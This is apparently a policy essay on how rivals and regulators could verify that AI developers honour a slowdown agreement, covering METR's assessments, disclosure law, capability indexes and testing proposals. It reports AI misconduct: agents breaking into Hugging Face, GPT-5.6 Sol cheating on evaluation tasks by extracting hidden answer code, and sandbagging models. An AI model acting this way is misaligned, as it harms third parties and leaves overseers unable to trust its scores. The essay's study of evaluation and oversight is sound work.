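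METR also used different evidence. It looked at internal performance figures for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. This trade-off is reasonable for assessing pace, because a long internal series of scores is better evidence of a trend than a few weeks with the newest model, provided that the developer produced the series honestly and for its own use.

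In October METR also published a lighter review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that the danger from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The terms of the three projects differed considerably:

| | Pilot, February to March | Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Review of Anthropic's risk report, October |
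|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Four | One | One |
| Main evidence | Internal models and non-public information | Internal data and interviews | The company's internal risk report |
| Company's power over the text | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently | Redact non-public information | Redact anything, or veto publication |
| Redactions | None important beyond those noted in the report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | None |

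In the second column, METR had more evidence than before, but the public saw less of the important evidence. METR could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the missing evidence in general terms in a table. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is fair and would be just as fair under a slowdown agreement, because the details that best show how fast a company is improving often also show how it is doing so.

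A rival could not check METR's reasoning, so it would have to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator could have reached a different figure from the same material.

The October review took place before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues expect later work to have different terms, which may be better.

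Results for internal models are also published late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. If an agreement had prohibited crossing that threshold, the other parties would have learned of the possible breach only after Anthropic's time horizon had nearly doubled, assuming a four-month doubling time.

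### Abilities that came to light without a score

Outsiders sometimes learn what an internal model can do because it does something they notice. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models. METR's president discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

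Such an incident is stronger evidence of ability than most tests, because the model got past a real company's defences, those of Hugging Face. A test may use a simulated network that is easier than a real one, and its grader may make mistakes.

The discoveries in cryptography came out in a more orderly way. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

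A discovery of this kind is difficult to fake, because experts can check the result without access to the model. The model's contribution is harder to judge, because researchers may have chosen the problem, guided the search over many attempts and discarded the failures. While the methods stay secret, a rival can conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal systems able to help find new weaknesses in important cryptography, but can't tell how far those systems are ahead of the public ones.

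Neither kind of event helps much in measuring how fast models are improving. Each shows that a model had an ability by a certain date, but the model may have had it for months before then. The events also come at irregular intervals and from only a few fields. A run of incidents could mean that models are improving quickly or that security is poor, and a year with few incidents could mean that progress is slow or that security is good. However, if an agreement sets a fixed ceiling on capabilities, a single confirmed event could prove a breach.

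A slowdown agreement would also make companies less willing to announce discoveries. At present, a striking result attracts customers, investors and staff. If rivals could also infer from it that the company had exceeded an agreed limit, the company might keep the result quiet or publish it without mentioning the model's role. Developers have less control over whether incidents become public, particularly when the victim is another company that can report the break-in itself.

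### What the law requires on internal models

The strongest existing rule is in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, and to send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. The European Union (EU) has a code of practice for general-purpose AI that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code asks for a report on each model that describes how the developer has used it and expects to use it, including to develop other models.

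Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that neither text specifies what information about internal models a developer must disclose or make public. They list New York's RAISE Act alongside these two as another source of private periodic reports to regulators. So officials may learn that a developer uses a powerful model internally and considers the risk low, without learning any of the model's scores.

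The public reporting requirements in these rules mostly take effect when a model is released. In California, a developer has to publish a report on a new frontier model when it makes the model available to others. The EU's AI Act mainly applies to general-purpose models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing that comes before. A developer that releases fewer models therefore has to publish less. Reporting at release is sensible for protecting customers, but it leaves out unreleased models, which matter most to a rival checking whether the developer has slowed down.

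Quarterly summaries would also have been slow in the case of Mythos Preview. A summary due three months after 24 February would have reached California in late May, more than six weeks after Anthropic published the system card. One due earlier might have mentioned the model sooner, but only state officials would have read it. Rival companies, whether in California, Britain or China, have no right to see these summaries.

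Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers fill part of this gap by reporting results on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research for every major internal update, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 1.7-fold in 90 days, so the reports would be somewhat out of date but still useful. They also suggest that developers disclose whether their public models are distilled or fine-tuned versions of the internal ones, and what share of the computing power used to run models inside the company goes to the internal ones. This would expose a company that sold a small model while its staff used a much larger one.

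Charnock and colleagues define internal models unusually broadly, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also buy it. Others count only models that nobody outside the developer can use. Under that narrower definition, a developer could stop a model from counting as internal by selling it to a few customers, while continuing to use it for research.

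Disclosure could also make racing worse. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose sending the sensitive figures to regulators or trusted third parties and publishing only summaries. That would protect secrets, but rivals, like readers of METR's redacted assessment, would be given a conclusion and have to trust whoever reached it.

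A more basic obstacle may be that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could check. Cotra (2026) makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. She worries that it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing such commitments. For example, the law does not require a company to define what it means by slowing one stage of training, and the published scores of models already on sale could not confirm that it had done so.

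### Whether the best models will stay inside

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research substantially. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company, government action or the version of the model.

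These numbers are only a rough guide. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may worry about the subject more than most. The researchers also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. By a broader count in the same study, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells a model able to do AI research is also selling it to its rivals. Ten interviewees mentioned scarce computing power, since chips that are serving customers can't also run experiments. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Six interviewees mentioned security, including the danger that others would copy a public model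 by training on its outputs.

Money was also the main argument against expecting companies to keep strong models to themselves, and it came up in ten interviews. Developers spend enormous sums and have to show investors growing revenue. A startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive and the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. Some interviewees doubted that a company could keep a strong model from customers while its competitors were selling theirs. Others expected employees to leak or boast, and seven thought governments might intervene to stop a company from withholding such a model.

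The history of Mythos Preview fits both sets of predictions. Anthropic withheld the model from the public for safety reasons and was also concerned about its cost. A leak revealed the model within a month, and a model of the same class was on general sale within 15 weeks. Commercial pressure seems to have limited the delay but not prevented it.

A slowdown agreement would weaken the competitive pressure to release models. A company that withholds a model today risks losing customers to a competitor with a better one. If all the leading companies agreed to release less, none would lose customers by waiting, and each could use its best model for research in the meantime. An agreement that covered only releases could therefore widen the gap between internal and public models and make published scores a worse guide to the frontier.

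## Past readings of AI progress as slowing or speeding up

Nobody has yet had to judge whether developers were keeping to a slowdown agreement, but people have judged the pace of AI progress from scores and releases for years. In late 2024 and again in August 2025, many concluded that progress was slowing, and both times the next year's scores showed otherwise. In 2026 they disagreed about whether progress had sped up. Establishing that progress had sped up at Anthropic took about a year, and even evaluators working inside the company could not measure the increase precisely.

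### Epoch AI's index as a measure of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index is convenient for checking these claims because it goes back to early 2023 and combines many benchmarks. It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The record among non-reasoning models rose by only six points a year.

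Scores on the index are fairly precise. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. At that precision, a single score would be enough to detect a halved pace after about seven months, compared with 11 months for METR's time horizon. But the index reflects only what its benchmarks cover, and its scores can change later. When Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method in November 2026, the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The 2024 scores given below were also calculated later, so nobody had them at the time.

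### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Many commentators concluded that AI was "hitting a wall".

The reports relied on leaks about unreleased models, but published scores partly supported them. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By May 2024 the highest score was only 2.6 points above GPT-4's.

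That slow stretch had ended before the reports appeared. In September, OpenAI had released two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored about ten points higher than GPT-4. It also had stronger models that it had not yet released. The full o1 came out in December and scored 142.7. OpenAI announced its successor, o3, later that month and released it in April 2025 with a score of 147.1. The leaks therefore described only the OpenAI research that was going badly.

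In November 2025, a year after the reports, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1. The record had risen 16 points in that year, compared with 10 in the previous 20 months.

The claim about Orion itself held up fairly well. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored five points less than o1, which was two months older. Making models larger had become a slower way to improve them than training them to reason. The mistake was to infer from one method's slowdown that the whole industry was slowing. A developer under a slowdown agreement could mislead its rivals in the same way by showing them real, disappointing results from one project while another project advanced.

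It took much longer to confirm that progress had sped up. In March 2025, METR suggested in its original paper on time horizons that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points. Results from METR's larger task set supported this in January 2026. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures of capability by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checking how well each predicted the later part.

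Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models heavily because a computer can check the answers. Other skills may not have sped up as much.

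### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, saw a modest improvement on o3, and again concluded that progress was slowing. GPT-5 scored three points more than o3, which was less than four months old. It scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4, but users had already received most of that gain with o1 and o3. GPT-5 was on trend, within a tenth of a point of a straight line fitted to the record scores from September 2024 to June 2026.

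OpenAI again had a stronger model that it had not released. In July it had announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months.

Two weeks after GPT-5's release, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. By this measure, progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, although many people at the time thought it was slowing.

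The disappointment was reasonable when measured against the highest hopes, but progress that falls short of a forecast of rapid acceleration has not necessarily slowed down. ryan_greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Developers had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without a very large jump in ability.

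By early August 2026 the record on the index was 162.5, or 12.5 points above GPT-5. This gain is slightly less than the trend of 14 points a year, but well within the margin of error. Time horizons grew faster. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-5's horizon was about 3.5 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced eight months later, reached at least 16 hours.

Specialists also misjudged what would come next. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 revised that to a good deal faster. In a 2026 exchange quoted in *AI #162*, the policy writer Dean Ball said his sense was that the most common view among middle-power governments was still that AI progress had hit a wall. Some of those governments might have to judge compliance with an international agreement.

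### How two indexes disagreed in 2026

Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, and METR calls that version AECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the two sets of benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

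In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the company's models had moved onto a steeper trend. The estimated increase depended on where the new trend began. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.9 times) if it began with Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.3 times) if it began with Opus 4.6, less than three months later. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, was back on the old trend.

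Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up as of August, as IFP pointed out at the time. Much of the disagreement disappears if Anthropic's models are separated from everyone else's on Epoch AI's own index. The table compares the best scores at the start and end of each period:

| Points gained per year on Epoch AI's index | February 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 |
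|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 13 | 22 | 24 |
| Best model from any developer | 15 | 18 | 22 |

By June, Anthropic's pace had risen 1.7-fold on the public index too, while the pace of the overall record had risen only 1.2-fold. Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up with OpenAI. Its best model was more than three points behind OpenAI's in October 2025 and slightly ahead by June 2026. Anthropic was describing one company and Epoch AI the whole frontier, so both could be right. Each figure in the table is based on only two scores, so an error of a few points in either would change it noticeably.

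The measured pace of AI progress can depend heavily on the dates chosen. On Epoch AI's index, every record score from September 2024 to June 2026 is within about two points of a single straight line. Yet the record rose by 9.5 points a year between December 2024 and October 2025 and by 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, so comparing only those two periods would suggest that the pace had more than doubled. The rates differ because the first period begins with a model slightly above the line and ends with one slightly below it, and the second does the reverse.

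The results also depended on which models were included. Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview. Even on Anthropic's index, the public models alone could be read as showing a one-time jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz had doubted this reading but considered it defensible until METR published scores for several unreleased models, which he thinks rule it out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

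dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and was less sure. A step up at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. So does a version in which the steeper trend begins ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to help build its successors. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The errors are large enough that the whole pattern could also be noise.

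On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. Weeks earlier, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues say the new score is above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted, but caution that it is "just one data point". Extending the straight-line trend from September 2024 to June 2026 gives about 168 for the release date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly six points, or five months, ahead. The public index had begun to match Anthropic's own index, seven months after Anthropic first reported a steeper trend.

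### METR's two examinations of Anthropic

METR first reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of Anthropic's argument rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it.

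METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about three months by then, and customers would probably have noticed such an ability. There would have been no such evidence from customers for an unreleased model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on nonpublic material, such as internal research tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

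METR's staff carried out the second examination inside Anthropic from August to October. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores Anthropic had produced.

METR dated each unreleased model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, to put internal and public models on one timeline. In its main analysis, AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

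When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own series would be the better guide. The calculation from Epoch AI's public scores gives similar results by November, 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.5 times for the overall record.

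METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress doubled, with a range of 1.3 to three times. This estimate also rests on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and most but not all of the team agreed with it. It covers only well-specified, easily graded tasks, and progress on messier work may be much slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, where models succeed only on much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

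METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

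In informal polls on Slack, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it is consistent with AI progress having doubled in pace. Capability depends on both algorithms, which research improves, and computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple economic model their labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

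### What inside access left open

Inside access showed that the newer unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. The access also let METR rule out one explanation that outsiders had found plausible, though dprkay points out that Mythos could still have had an unusually large training run even if computing power was growing no faster overall.

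Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause of the increase. It was unclear whether Anthropic had passed this threshold. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

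In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that the company already had. An agreement that banned developers from doubling their pace would have led to the same dispute. Estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, so neither an accuser nor a defender could have proved its case, even after 11 weeks inside the company.

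An agreement that limited inputs would have had a different problem. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Plans that ask developers to move computing power away from capability research would rely heavily on such a check.

### How quickly scores showed a change

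These cases include two real changes of pace, both speed-ups. The first came with reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024. METR suspected an acceleration six months later and had better evidence after 16 months. The second was at Anthropic, whose pace increased around October 2025. Anthropic reported a steeper trend after six months, while METR's assessment and the first clearly above-trend score on Epoch AI's index came after 13 months.

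A slowdown would probably take longer to establish than a speedup of the same proportion. If the index normally rises by 14 points a year, doubling the pace puts scores 14 points above the old trend after a year, but halving it puts them only seven points below. Neither claim of slowing was correct for the frontier as a whole, so no slowdown that a developer chose to make has yet shown up in the scores. The nearest thing to a real slowdown was the flat year after GPT-4. Even that is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, and the best-known reports that progress had hit a wall appeared only after the record had begun to climb again.

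The developers in these cases had little reason to appear to be progressing slowly. The main exception is Anthropic's August report, since a company may prefer its models to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. OpenAI responded within weeks to claims that AI progress had hit a wall by announcing o3, four months before most people could use it. If a slowdown agreement had been in force, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep o3 secret and leave the disappointing reports about Orion unanswered.

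## Proposals for making shared scores better evidence of restraint

A detailed 2023 plan for tying a pause to test results lets developers keep working while their models score low, which gives them a reason to keep scores low. Later proposals mostly leave that incentive in place and try to make misleading low scores harder to produce. For example, testers could arrive on dates the developer doesn't choose, or train the model themselves. Each change would prevent only some misleading scores. People who want inspectors inside the companies would use scores for only a small part of the checking.

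### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a plan based on evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A model "fails" if it shows a sufficiently dangerous capability. Its developer then stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any of those already on sale, and publishes no related research. Other developers are told of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might require harder and more varied tests than the ones that caused the pause.

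Alaga and Schuett don't say where the danger threshold should be or what makes two models similar. They do describe four versions of the plan:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides that work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody formally, only public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
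| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

"Coordinated Pausing" favors a mutual auditor in the near term, because it would be fairly effective and has a realistic chance of happening. Eventually, the paper wants the law to require pausing, because a developer under a private contract could decide to carry on and pay the penalty.

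All four versions reward low scores. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars in revenue, and Alaga and Schuett recognise that developers might, deliberately or not, run tests in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. They suggest keeping the questions and parts of the method secret, and using long tests with people involved at several stages. These remedies do little against a developer that submits an old checkpoint. A slowdown agreement is meant to make developers pass by building less capable models, but submitting a model weaker than their best is much cheaper.

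Because one failure makes every developer pause, some developers could also gain from a high score. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a trailing one might trigger one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose making the evaluations transparent so that other researchers can check them, but this conflicts with keeping the method secret.

Axios reported that OpenAI paused after its agents compromised Hugging Face. The pause resembled the plan's second step, but it was prompted by that incident rather than a failed test, and no agreement required OpenAI's rivals to pause too.

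### When to test, and which model

Testing at release lets the developer choose the test date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing on fixed dates, as in METR's periodic risk reports, would produce results even when a company releases nothing. But if tests were quarterly, a developer that knew the dates could finish a model the day after one test and use it for almost three months before the next.

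Random dates prevent this kind of planning, but they make new models wait longer for a test on average. With a fixed test every 90 days, a new model waits 45 days on average. If inspectors were equally likely to come on any day, and came once every 90 days on average, the average wait would be 90 days, because random visits sometimes leave long gaps. Choosing one random day in each quarter reduces the average to about 53 days, but after an early visit the developer would know that nobody was coming back until the next quarter.

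Forecasts are a poor substitute for frequent tests. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected that OpenAI's models might, in the worst case, reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally for 60 days. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, on a newer set of tasks. This doesn't refute METR's six-month forecast, which covered only OpenAI, but rivals would be unwise to go that long without a new test.

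Testing on fixed or random dates doesn't help if the developer can hand over an old checkpoint. Inspectors need to test the best internal model, and in METR's first exercise they relied on the companies to say which model that was. Computing records could provide a cross-check. Larsen and Dean want each company to keep a database of its computing jobs, including the chip-hours used, the user and the model. If the database shows staff running a model that the inspectors have never seen, the inspectors have tested the wrong one. Larsen and Dean think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would probably be enough to find a model that the whole staff uses every day, but not a checkpoint that ten researchers keep to themselves.

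Inspectors can also check that the model they tested is the one in use. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited was not the version OpenAI released. They suggest comparing hashes, short codes that are calculated from a model's weights and change if the weights do. Matching hashes prove that two copies are identical, but not that the developer has no better model.

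Evaluators who work inside the company would have a better chance of finding out which models it is using. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. That access matters because an employee can often see which models colleagues are using, while an outside evaluator working on an agreed project may see only the model the company provides.

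### What testers may do with the model

Permission to train the model is the most useful access against sandbagging, because training recovered the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the auditing game. It doesn't help with a weak checkpoint, which has no hidden ability to recover. It is also hard to get. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to a "railfree" version and a guide to OpenAI's own scaffold, but not permission to train the model.

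Reasoning records help testers to see how a model got its result. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon then depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
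|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Seven months earlier, the choice of rule had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It relied partly on other scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

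Under a slowdown agreement, a developer would prefer to report the 11.3 hours, and could defend that choice because the figure follows METR's standard method. It could also lower its score by not discouraging cheating. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a small change in the instructions might change the score. The parties should therefore agree on the wording and the grading rule in advance, and report the score under all three treatments.

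Access to full records also exposes faulty tasks, which a developer that wanted low scores would have no reason to report. METR found seven problematic tasks by reading through failed runs. Without them, the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by about the same proportion, so the faults had not distorted the comparison between the two models. OpenAI's guidance on what can distort outside evaluations lists broken tasks alongside refusals, contamination and sandbagging.

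### Signed assurances from the developer

Testers can't discover everything from a model, so METR also asks the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the "assurance checklist" was new with its evaluation of GPT-5, and extending the approach to more capable models will take considerable work. METR later published a summary of OpenAI's assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table shows how some of them would apply to a slowdown agreement:

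| OpenAI's assurance | What it would help to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model | Developer sandbagging | An old checkpoint with nothing suppressed |
| METR has any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically | Deliberate under-elicitation | Moderate improvements, and techniques that nobody looked for |
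| No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results | Much higher internal scores | Evidence that contradicts them only indirectly |
| The measured capabilities fit the growth in effective training compute | A surprisingly weak result from a large training run | A developer that misstates the size of the run |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Misleading reasoning records | Indirect pressure |

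METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. For a slowdown agreement, the checklist would need at least one more statement, that the tested model is the most capable one the developer has. It would also need numbers, because a developer could argue that a technique that doubled its model's time horizon was not "drastic".

A named senior researcher could sign the answers, which would turn a misleading omission into a false statement that the researcher is responsible for. In the US, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, so the penalty could be severe if the answers went to the government. Checking the answers would still require other evidence, such as computing records or testimony from staff.

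### Tests by a competitor

A rival company has the skill to test a frontier model and, under a slowdown agreement, a reason to look hard for a high score. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar for safety in the summer of 2025, when each ran its internal tests on the other's released models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface (OpenAI, 2025).

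OpenAI and Anthropic mostly studied how each other's models tended to behave, such as whether they would deceive people or resist attempts to get around their safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic also tested abilities a model could use to undermine safety evaluations and oversight. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had better access to them. On one test of resistance to manipulation, the Claude models did about as well as OpenAI's o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

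Testing by competitors would help most when a developer puts too little effort into testing its own models. It would not reveal an unreleased model if it followed the 2025 exercise, which covered only models that anybody could already use. Extending it to internal models would show competitors what a company was about to sell and perhaps how the company had built it. A competitor might also exaggerate a result to force a pause, so a neutral party would have to confirm any high score.

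In an earlier survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny by other laboratories was one of the least popular measures, though the average answer was still positive, at 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the laboratories averaged 1.2 and those from civil society 0.2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Protection for staff

Employees may know about a model that inspectors have never seen. Alaga and Schuett suggest a programme through which staff could tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator that their company had skipped its evaluations. They also expect it to deter manipulation, since managers who need several teams to cooperate would have to trust them all to keep quiet.

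How well whistleblower protection works depends on how many people know there is something to report. Suppose each of them has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 64%, but if five know, it is 10%. Better protection that raised each person's chance to 5% would raise these figures to 92% and 23%. In practice, the chances are not fully independent, because colleagues share loyalties and often own stock in the company.

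Whistleblower protection is best at exposing a strong model in wide internal use, which release-based scores miss. It is much weaker against a few managers who quietly give the testing team too few engineers. It also needs a suitable law. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, but a model that merely exceeds an agreed pace might not count as a serious danger.

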